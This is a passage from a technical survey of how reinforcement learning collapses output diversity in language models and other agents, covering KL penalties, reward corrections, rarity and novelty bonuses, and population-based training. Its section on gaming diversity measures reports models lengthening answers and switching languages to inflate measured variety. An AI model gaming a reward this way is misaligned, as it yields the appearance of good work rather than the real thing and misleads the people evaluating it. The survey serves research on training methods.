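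If two answers have equal rewards, the last term in the formula vanishes and they keep the reference model's odds at every value of $\beta$. An answer that was 100 times less likely than an equally correct one stays 100 times less likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second source of single-answer targets, though it produces them only if the reference model already strongly favours one correct answer. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when correct answers earn 1 and all others 0, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the reference model gives ten correct answers equal probability, the target does too.

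With rewards of this kind, a very small $\beta$ also barely improves accuracy. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, Dymetman's formula gives a target that is right 90% of the time at $\beta = 0.23$ and 99.96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Reducing $\beta$ further to 0.001 can add at most 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, but it slows the correction of random drift among the right answers by a factor of a hundred.

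A trainer can also measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as $\sum_i a_i \log(a_i/p_i)$. The slope of the objective then gives outcome $i$ a payoff of $r_i + \beta a_i/p_i$, which rises much faster as the outcome becomes rare. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this version can also produce single-answer targets, and equally rewarded answers again keep the reference odds. But it leaves worse answers with much more probability. With two answers of equal reference probability, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium odds in favour of the better answer are about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

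### Models that cannot represent the target

A neural network may be unable to match the target. Dymetman tested the consequences on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot spread its probability over the nine correct sequences in the reference model's proportions. Gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at $\beta = 0.2$, and 97% on the sequence of three zeros at $\beta = 0.1$.

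Dymetman attributes this to small values of $\beta$, which make correctness outweigh closeness to the reference model. This explains the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, but not the loss of two more. A policy that picks its first token at random and copies it twice is always correct. With suitable probabilities for the first token, it is also closer to the reference model than a policy that always writes three zeros, so it scores higher at every positive $\beta$. The final drop from three answers to one was therefore a failure of gradient ascent to maximise the objective.

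### A reward correction for unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The trainer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as the anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer $i$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r_i = r_z + \beta \log\frac{a_z}{a_i}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The change for good answers is usually small. If the anchor is 100 times as likely as another good answer under the reference model and $\beta = 0.01$, that answer's reward rises by 0.046. Substituting the corrected reward into the formula for the target cancels $a_i$, which makes all good answers equally likely.

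The corrected reward is still fixed, because it depends on the reference model and not on the current policy, so the frequency dependence comes from the penalty. Together they give each good answer a constant minus $\beta \log p_i$, which is a plain entropy bonus among the good answers. Each wording counts as a separate outcome, so an idea that the model can word in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the share of an idea it can word in only one. Fitness sharing would put those wordings in one niche.

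In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to write either 1 or 2 and received the same reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to write. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often. The theory of targets explains only part of the ordinary runs' failure, because it predicts that both answers keep their original odds. Complete collapse, particularly onto the less likely answer, suggests self-reinforcement and random drift, which weak penalties correct too slowly.

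A second test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative requests. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that measures each answer's reward against the average of the others in its group.

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
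| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, opposite KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality and produced more distinct kinds of answer, although the standard errors for the number of kinds are about 0.25, so only the last row stands out. It did not recover the diversity of meaning that the model lost in training. In two drug-design tasks, MARA raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules by 4–12%, but a measure of how many structurally separate groups they formed did not improve. Giving every good outcome equal probability evidently does not guarantee many different kinds of outcome.

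### Counting visits to states

In a task with many steps, varied actions can still lead to similar results. Suppose a program starts at one end of a corridor of 100 cells and steps forwards or backwards at random. Its actions have the highest possible entropy, but after 100 steps it is usually within ten cells of the start. For the program to explore the corridor, the objective has to depend on which cells it visits.

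A state is a situation the program can be in, such as a cell of the corridor. The visit frequency of state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,(q_0 + \gamma q_1 + \gamma^2 q_2 + \dots)$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the program is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies $d(s,a)$ add up to one. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. This sum is linear in the frequencies, so the collapse argument applies.

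*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies concave objectives $F(d)$, for which the average of two lists of visit frequencies scores at least as high as the average of their two scores. Examples include the entropy of the visits and closeness to an expert's visit frequencies. Researchers call these problems convex Markov decision processes, because maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex. Such a problem is generally not convex in the policy's action probabilities, but it is convex in the visit frequencies (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

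### Why no fixed reward has the same optima

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some tasks and some concave objectives, no fixed reward for states and actions has exactly the same set of optimal visit frequencies as the objective.

The proof uses the fact that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, because choosing randomly among actions earns an average of their expected totals, which can't exceed the best of them. So if every optimal policy for a concave objective is random, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

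*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimal example with one state and two actions. Entropy is highest only when the policy takes each action half the time. If one action has a higher reward than the other, the only optimal policy is to take it every time. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including the even split. The lemma therefore rules out a fixed reward under which the even split is the only optimum, but allows one under which it is one of many.

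### Revising the reward after each round

Zahavy and colleagues get around this by changing the reward during training. They describe the method as a game between a policy player, which chooses visit frequencies, and a cost player, which sets the rewards. Because $F$ is concave, its value at any point is the lowest value that any of its tangent planes has there. Each tangent plane is a fixed reward plus a constant. The cost player looks for the plane with the lowest value at the policy player's frequencies, and the policy player looks for the frequencies that make that value as high as possible.

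In one version, each round has three steps:

1. The cost player averages the visit frequencies of all earlier policies.
2. It sets the reward for each state and action to the slope of $F$ at that average. For entropy, this is $-\log \bar d(s,a)$ minus a constant, where $\bar d$ is the average, so rarely visited states and actions pay more.
3. The policy player uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for this reward, and its visit frequencies join the average.

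Suppose the first three policies in the two-action task took actions A, B and A. Their average is two thirds A, so leaving out the constant, the reward is 0.41 for A and 1.10 for B. The fourth policy always takes B, which brings the average to one half and makes the two rewards equal. If the fifth policy takes A, the average becomes 60% A, and B again has the higher reward.

Every policy in this sequence is deterministic, and the policies keep switching between A and B. Only their average approaches the even split. Similarly, many preference-training methods guarantee convergence only for the average of past policies. Zahavy and colleagues prove that with suitable algorithms for the two players, the average's shortfall after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

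Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, had already used this kind of revised reward to spread visits evenly over states. Their final policy picks one of the stored policies at random at the start of each run and keeps it, so a single run may show little variety even when the runs together cover every state. A trainer who wants one policy can instead use one that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\bar d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} \bar d(s,a')$, which gives the same visit frequencies. Averaging the stored policies' action probabilities in each state does not generally work, because some policies visit a state more often than others.

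The logarithm would give an infinite reward to states that no policy has visited, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant to each frequency before taking the logarithm. The number of rounds in their guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states for smooth objectives, but it does for entropy, because more states require a smaller constant. With 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 100 million rounds, although this is a worst-case bound.

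The same problem can describe a large population. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) draws on a proof by Geist and colleagues that every problem of this type is equivalent to a mean-field game. In such a game, each member's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed, and the population is so large that one member's choice has no effect on that distribution. If the reward is the slope of $F$ at the population's visit frequencies, the solutions of the original problem are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. When $F$ is entropy, more crowded states give less reward, and at equilibrium no member can gain by visiting different states.

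### Larger tasks and single policies

Counting visits becomes impractical when a task has too many states to list. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) addresses this for tasks where a modest number of known features describes how actions change the state. In each round, its algorithm estimates the current policy's visit frequencies from these features and uses the slope of the objective as the reward. It also gives extra value to states and actions with little data, so that the policy explores them.

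If the program collects new data in every round, the amount it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. Reusing data from earlier policies reduces this to $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from an error that depends on the type of policy. With reuse, halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as much data instead of sixteen. Both rates match those for ordinary rewards in similar settings, so revising the reward does not change how fast the amount of data grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The guarantee again applies to a policy chosen at random from all those produced in training.

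Bagatella and colleagues get a single policy by adding an entropy bonus on actions to a fixed reward. They prove that for any differentiable objective $F$ and any allowed error, there is a fixed reward that, with this bonus, has an optimal policy scoring within that error of the best possible. In the two-action task with $\beta = 1$, rewards of $\log 0.7$ and $\log 0.3$ make a 70–30 split the only optimum, but choosing those rewards requires knowing the desired split in advance. For larger tasks, Bagatella and colleagues train policies for many rewards on recorded data, then search these for the policy with the highest value of $F$.

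## Extra reward for rare correct answers in language models

A language model can give too many different answers to a question for anyone to list them all and track how often each appears. But the usual training method samples several answers to the same question at once, and a program can count repeats within that small group. Most rarity rewards for language models start from this count.

### Groups of answers and pass@k

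For each question, GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each of the $G$ sampled answers with the group's average reward $\bar r$. It then divides the difference by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has six correct answers with reward 1 and two wrong answers with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

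Researchers often judge the trained model by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ samples is $1-(1-q)^k$. A model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16, while a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly scores 50% on pass@1 and over 99.9% on pass@16.

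Variety raises pass@k when the model can't predict which approach will work. But pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, since a model that repeats one correct answer to each question gets a perfect score for every $k$.

### Dividing the reward by the answer's share

Sinha and colleagues call their remedy for collapse inverse probability scaling. It replaces the reward $r_i$ with $r_i/p_i$, where the training program treats the probability $p_i$ in the denominator as a constant. The average scaled reward is then $R = \sum_k r_k$, and the softmax rule from the first section becomes

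$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\right) = r_i - p_i R$$

The factor $p_i$, which made the likelier of two equal outcomes gain, has cancelled out of the reward term. The logits stop moving when

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, as in fitness sharing between separate peaks. Sinha and colleagues prove that exact training converges to this distribution. In the running example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the log-ratio of the first outcome to the second falls at a rate of 0.25. Without the scaling, it rose at a rate of 0.025.

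The scaling also fixes the slow recovery of rare outcomes under softmax training. When an outcome's probability is close to zero, its logit rises at a rate of almost $r_i$, however rare the outcome is.

For language models, Sinha and colleagues estimate $p_i$ as the answer's share of the group and then apply GRPO as usual. Suppose the six correct answers in the earlier group are five copies of answer A and one of answer B. Each copy of A has a scaled reward of $1/(5/8) = 1.6$, B has 8 and the wrong answers have 0. After normalisation, the advantages are −0.17 for each A, 2.54 for B and −0.85 for each wrong answer. Training therefore makes A less likely even though it is correct, because A is so common that its scaled reward is below the group mean of 2.

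### Whether collapse is inevitable without scaling

Sinha and colleagues present this change as necessary because they consider collapse inevitable under expected reward. As the first section explained, the expected update is zero when every answer earns the same reward. While some wrong answers remain, the more common of two correct answers gains on the other, but slowly. If the two have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.10, the log-ratio of the two correct answers rises at a rate of 0.018. With scaling, it would fall at a rate of 0.36.

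The abstract also says that collapse happens regardless of entropy regularisation, but the theorem applies only when the objective is expected reward. An entropy bonus changes the objective, and the new optimum gives tied outcomes equal shares, as the previous section explained. A summary table near the end of the paper makes only the weaker claim that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

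### Tests on problems with many valid answers

HypoSpace is a set of problems that each have several valid answers, which a program can list in full. One task asks for diagrams of cause and effect that fit some observations, another for block structures that match a view from above, and a third for logical expressions that fit partial data. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each task, giving a reward of 1 for any valid answer. They then measured what share of all valid answers the trained model found. The table also includes FlowRL, another method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

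| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are far larger than the variation between the five training runs, but they come from tasks that suit the method especially well, because a program can check exactly whether two answers are the same. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from GRPO destroying variety and how much from scaling adding it.

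A smaller experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up at the end point with 35 paths almost every time, while scaling kept the two about equally common. The scaled policy still used only a few of the paths to each end point, because the reward depends on how often each end point is reached, whatever the path.

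Sinha and colleagues also used the method to design drug-like molecules and compared it with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method. They counted the different molecules that scored above a threshold. In the easier task, the count rose from 5,695 with REINVENT to 7,371 with their method at a threshold of 0.80, and from 418 to 1,580 at 0.85. In the harder task, which restricted the chemical reactions available for making the molecule, it rose from 1 to 1,478 at 0.80 and from 0 to 20 at 0.85.

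These results are weaker evidence about scaling than the HypoSpace results, because there was no comparison with plain GRPO. Some or all of the gain may come from replacing REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO. If every molecule in a batch is different, they all have the same share, and dividing the rewards by that share has no effect once GRPO has normalised them.

### The size of the group

An answer's share of a small group is a poor estimate of its probability. If an answer appears in the group, its copies receive a total scaled reward of $G r_i$, however many there are. If it doesn't appear, it receives nothing. With groups of 16, an answer with probability 0.1% therefore has an expected total reward about 60 times smaller than an equally good answer with probability 50%. Scaling by exact probabilities would make these expected totals equal, but scaling by group shares lets self-reinforcement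 return for answers too rare to appear in most groups.

Larger groups detect more rare answers but also produce more extreme rewards, since a single answer in a group of 64 has its reward multiplied by 64. Sinha and colleagues limit this by setting a minimum for the estimated share. They tested 15 combinations on the cause-and-effect task, where plain GRPO recovered 16.0% of the valid answers:

| Group size | Minimum share 1% | Minimum share 10% | Minimum share 20% |
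|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The first row is constant because an answer in a group of four always has a share of at least 25%, so none of the minimums applies. Groups of four barely improve on GRPO. The other results follow no clear pattern, and the 43.9% in the main comparison is the highest of the 15. That setting treats an answer that appears once in 16 samples the same as one that appears three times. Holding back a few dominant answers may therefore matter more than measuring exactly how rare the others are, although the same minimum did badly with groups of 32.

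### Answers that never repeat exactly

Two essays can make the same argument without sharing a sentence, but a program that counts only exact repeats would treat them as different answers. If every answer in a group is unique, scaling rewards by frequency changes nothing.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of crowding. They convert each outcome into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar outcomes close together. If outcome $i$ has embedding $y_i$, its scaled reward is

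$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^G \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

This is fitness sharing with a smooth sharing function, where the width $h$ acts as the sharing radius. If $h$ is very small, each outcome's crowding score includes only that outcome, and the rewards don't change. If $h$ is very large, every outcome has the same crowding score, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of dividing by it.

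One test of the method was a navigation task with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO sent every run to the same peak, while the scaled version sent between 23.6% and 25.8% of runs to each. The scaled version's average reward was lower, at 4.59 compared with 6.96 for GRPO, partly because GRPO's runs were concentrated tightly around the top of their peak.

In a second test, a language model rewrote short descriptions for an image generator. The results depended heavily on the reward. When the reward combined attractiveness with fit to the original description, scaling raised the estimated number of distinct images from 8.8 to 13.0 and left the fit score at 0.24. When every image with a fit score above 0.20 earned the same reward, scaling raised the estimate from 9.5 to 20.1 but lowered the fit score from 0.26 to 0.22.

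The second reward gives the same score to a barely acceptable image as to an excellent one, so the policy can gain diversity by moving towards the threshold. Some of the extra diversity consists of images that match the description less well. The estimated number of distinct images also varied with the width, from 10.0 at a width of 10 to 19.8 at 25 and 12.1 at 30. The fit score was lowest at 25, where diversity peaked. These tests don't cover reasoning problems, where embeddings would have to distinguish a new method from a new wording.

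### Rewarding rare strategies

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, larger than the one in training, to make that distinction. This judge model reads all the answers in a group and sorts them by strategy, ignoring wording and small steps. In the paper's example, the equation $x^2-5x+6=0$, two solutions that use the quadratic formula but show different amounts of working belong together, while a solution by factoring counts as a different strategy.

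If $f_i$ is the number of answers in the group that use the same strategy as answer $i$, the new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 1$, five correct answers that share a strategy receive the same total reinforcement as one correct answer with a strategy of its own. The judge's clusters are niches, as in fitness sharing, but the program divides the advantage and not the raw reward.

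Because of that difference, a wrong answer is penalised less when its method is common, since dividing a negative advantage makes the penalty smaller. Suppose six of eight answers use the quadratic formula and one of the six contains a slip. The seventh solves the equation by factoring, and the eighth tries a graph and fails. With $\alpha = 1$, the answer with the slip has an advantage of −0.29 and the failed graph has −1.73. This is positive frequency dependence, and it could discourage unfamiliar methods, which may fail several times before they succeed.

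In uniqueness-aware training, the method of Hu, Wang and colleagues, a group of eight correct answers also gives no signal. Every advantage is zero before the division, so it stays zero even if seven answers use one strategy and the eighth uses another. The method therefore encourages variety only on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. This limitation matters little for pass@k, which can't improve on problems the model always solves, but it matters more for someone who wants several different correct solutions. Inverse probability scaling does distinguish between the eight answers if it counts each strategy as an outcome, because it divides the rewards before GRPO subtracts the average.

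Hu, Wang and colleagues summarise their results with AUC@K, the average of pass@k for $k$ from 1 to $K$. The table gives the AUC@K of a 7-billion-parameter model before training, after GRPO and after uniqueness-aware training. The tests are AIME (a school mathematics competition), the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), olympiad physics and medical diagnosis.

| $K$ | Model | AIME | HLE | Physics | Medicine |
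|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Before training | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.555 |
| 64 | GRPO | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.560 |
| 64 | Uniqueness-aware | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.564 |
| 128 | Before training | 0.207 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.623 |
| 128 | GRPO | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.270 | 0.628 |
| 128 | Uniqueness-aware | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.632 |
| 256 | Before training | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
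| 256 | GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| 256 | Uniqueness-aware | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

GRPO alone left the model worse than it was before training on AIME at every budget, and on physics at the largest one. Uniqueness-aware training beat GRPO in all twelve comparisons, but only tied with the untrained model on HLE at $K = 256$. The consistency of the gains over GRPO is more convincing than their size, which is under 0.01 in medicine. On a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the method also beat two other techniques for preserving exploration, by 0.012 on HLE and 0.004 on physics at $K = 64$. The tables give no margins of error for differences this small.

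The researchers also checked whether the model used more strategies. They collected human solutions to 20 difficult AIME problems, identified the distinct methods in them, and counted how many of these methods appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 samples. The trained model found more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five human methods, compared with two before training. Because only correct answers count, a model that solves a hard problem more often will tend to find more methods even if its approaches are no more varied. A comparison with the GRPO model would have helped to separate these effects.

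### Novelty bonuses for correct answers

Adding a bonus avoids both side effects of dividing the advantage. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give each correct answer a novelty score of one minus its similarity to the closest other answer. The comparison includes the rest of the group and up to six earlier correct answers to the same question. The program adds this score to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards:

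$$A_i' = A_i + \gamma\, b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the novelty score, which is zero for wrong answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the bonus. All wrong answers in a group keep the same penalty, whether they are common or rare. If every answer is correct, the advantages $A_i$ are zero, but the bonuses still favour more unusual answers.

The bonus depends only on an answer's closest match in the group, so it measures frequency crudely. An answer with one exact copy gets no bonus, just like an answer with five. If two strategies have probabilities of 70% and 30% and both appear several times in most groups, the bonus does little to even them out.

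On six mathematics tests, the full method raised a small model's average pass@1 from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The full method also restarts failed attempts from a promising intermediate step. The novelty bonus alone gave gains of 4.0 and 4.2 percentage points. Measuring novelty by overlapping runs of four words instead of embeddings lowered pass@1 by only 1 point but pass@16 by 5, as one would expect if some differently worded answers used the same solution.

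A bonus can be too large even when only correct answers receive it. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 reduced pass@1 to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both below the scores for plain GRPO.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, derive a safe limit on the diversity weight $\lambda$ in a simpler objective. The objective is the average reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus $\lambda$ times the average distance between two randomly chosen answers. Moving a little probability from correct answers to wrong ones lowers the average reward by 1 per unit of probability moved. It can raise the distance term by at most $2\lambda D$ per unit, where $D$ is the largest possible distance, because a moved answer can be either member of the pair. If $\lambda$ is below $1/(2D)$, any such move lowers the objective, so the best policy gives only correct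 answers. It uses every distinct kind of correct answer if answers of different kinds are further apart than answers of the same kind.

This training method has no answer key, so it treats the group's most common final answer as correct. Answers that agree with the majority receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more novel reasoning earns a higher reward. Among minority answers, a rare one is therefore penalised less than a common one, the opposite of what happens in uniqueness-aware training. This makes sense without an answer key, because the majority may be wrong and one of the minority answers may be right.

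The reward here includes novelty before normalisation, so novelty has a large effect when all the answers in a group agree. Their rewards then differ only in novelty, and GRPO scales these differences up to the same spread as in any other group. As a result, the less novel half of the answers can have negative advantages even though all of them may be correct.

After training on 500 mathematics problems with the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% on pass@16 for the 2025 AIME, compared with 29.9% after training on the majority vote alone. The score was 34.8% without the novelty reward and 31.3% without another part of the method, a looser limit on how far one update can raise a probability. The novelty reward therefore contributed to the gain but was not the only cause.

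### Several viewpoints in one answer

Some training methods reward variety within each answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to list several reasonable views on a moral or social question. Their reward measures coverage, which is the share of reference viewpoints that the answer matches, and uniqueness, which is the share of its listed views that are not near-duplicates of one another. A language model wrote the reference viewpoints, and people reviewed them.

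This "uniqueness" reward gives a complete answer the same score however common that answer is in the group or in the policy, so the collapse argument still applies. A model could give the same list of viewpoints every time without losing reward. That may be acceptable to a reader who wants all the main views at once, but it doesn't preserve variety across answers.

The balance between the two parts matters. On questions with five reference viewpoints, a 3-billion-parameter model scored as follows, with coverage measured by a separate language model that checks whether the answer expresses each viewpoint:

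| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage score | Distinct views |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

When the reward measured only coverage, the answers kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps. A longer list has more chances to match a reference viewpoint, so the model could raise its coverage by adding more text. Including uniqueness in the reward stopped this growth, because repeated views lowered the reward. When uniqueness was weighted more heavily, the views became only slightly more distinct and the answers covered far fewer of the reference viewpoints.

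### Gaming the measure of diversity

Changing the length of answers is one of several easy ways for a model to make them look diverse. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that models also switched languages, since a sentence in another language can have a very different embedding without containing a new idea. Its method, MoDA, has the model answer under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for its distance from the closest of the other five. Only answers above a quality threshold qualify for this reward, and MoDA separately penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. It sets the threshold for each question from the scores of five answers by the original model.

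Training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding a quality score to a diversity score also worked poorly. A low weight on diversity had a modest effect, while weights ten or a hundred times higher increased variety but reduced general ability. With the threshold, an 8-billion-parameter model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, more than twice as many as before training. Its average accuracy on general tests also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

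The threshold does not prevent every loss of quality. In a version of the model that reasons before answering, diversity on one creative benchmark roughly tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The method's sample answers also show that some measured variety can be shallow. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave five new titles, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

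A diversity measure can also miss a collapse without any gaming. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) train a model to design proteins that fold into a given shape, and penalise the average similarity between the embeddings of its designs. They prove that this average equals the squared length of the mean embedding when every embedding has length 1. If half the designs have one embedding and the other half have its exact opposite, the mean is zero, so the penalty is zero even though the model produces only two kinds of design. A policy that spreads its designs evenly in all directions gets the same penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may miss collapse onto a few symmetrically placed groups.

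How often this cancellation happens depends on the embeddings. Hu, Jia and colleagues found no negative similarities between the mathematical answers in their runs, so those answers could not cancel out. If two groups of answers are unrelated, with a similarity of zero, the average similarity is 0.5. With ten such groups it is 0.1, so the penalty does favour more groups. Measures based on the closest match, as in *ExTra* and MoDA, avoid the cancellation because every answer in a tight group has a near-copy and earns almost no bonus.

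## Population-based training and leagues of game-playing agents

Rarity rewards act on the answers of a single model. Researchers can also train several models side by side, and whether these stay varied without a bonus for rarity depends on how they compete. In population-based training, copies of strong networks replace weak ones, and the score used to choose them usually doesn't depend on how many similar networks there already are. In a league, game-playing agents earn their scores by beating one another, so an agent's score depends on which others are present.

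### Copying strong networks and perturbing their settings

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted to tune hyperparameters automatically. These are the settings that a researcher normally chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The best values often change as training proceeds. Their method starts many networks with different random weights and settings, and each network then repeats four steps:

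1. It trains with its own settings, for one to ten million steps in the reinforcement learning tests.
2. The program measures its performance, for example as the average reward over its last ten attempts at the task.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20% of the population, it copies the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20%.
4. After copying, the program multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training resumes.

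The method is good at producing one strong network. On 15 navigation and memory tasks, the best of 40 networks averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 that trained with random settings and never copied one another. On four Atari games, the average was 181% with the method and 147% without it.

### How a fixed score narrows the population

A network's score does not depend on the other networks, although its rank does. A worse network therefore never outranks a better one by being rare, and a successful type's score does not fall as the type becomes common.

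Suppose 20 networks are ranked at the same time each round, and each of the bottom four copies one of the top four at random. If one network and its descendants always rank highest, their number grows on average from one to two in the first round and to four in the second. They then fill all four top places, so they gain four networks a round and make up the whole population after about six rounds in total.

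Copying removes lines of descent even when all the networks are equally good and luck alone decides their ranks. In that case, every network in a population of 20 would descend from the same starting network after roughly 65 rounds, and a population of 40 would take about twice as long. This is the same random drift that eliminates tied outcomes under a fixed reward. Perturbation makes the copies' settings differ, but it can't bring back a lost line.

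Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, every final network descended from a single initial network. Several lines survived for a long time before the others died out, so the population explored more than one solution for a while. Small populations benefit less from copying. On the game Amidar, a population of 80 networks scored 3,018 with copying and 2,055 without it, while a population of 10 scored 1,511 with copying and 1,742 without, although the gap for 10 networks is within the variation between runs.

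Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, derive an equation for a very large population. If the networks train for a long time between comparisons, and selection and perturbation are both weak, the density $\rho(h)$ of networks with settings $h$ follows

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \rho\,\big(\bar F(h) - \langle \bar F \rangle\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta\rho$$

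Here $\bar F(h)$ summarises how well networks trained with settings $h$ tend to perform, and $\langle \bar F \rangle$ is its average over the population. The first term is the replicator equation with a fixed reward. The second spreads networks to nearby settings, at a rate that depends on the size $\sigma$ of the perturbations. If one setting is best, all the lasting variety comes from the second term and consists of small variations around that setting.

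Borghi and colleagues also ran the method on a function with four equally good optima. Their 100,000 agents gathered around one of them. The agents all started near the origin, where the slope favours that optimum, so the run did not test whether groups already established at all four would persist. But the method gave an agent no extra reward for being alone at another optimum, whereas fitness sharing would have.

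### Early gains and lost variety

Frequent copying also favours settings that improve networks quickly. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network at once, even when keeping it high would have produced a better one later. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that the original method therefore cuts the learning rate too early. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, its schedules gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Dalibard and Jaderberg raised the average to 76.5% by judging some networks on how fast copies of them improved under settings from later in training.

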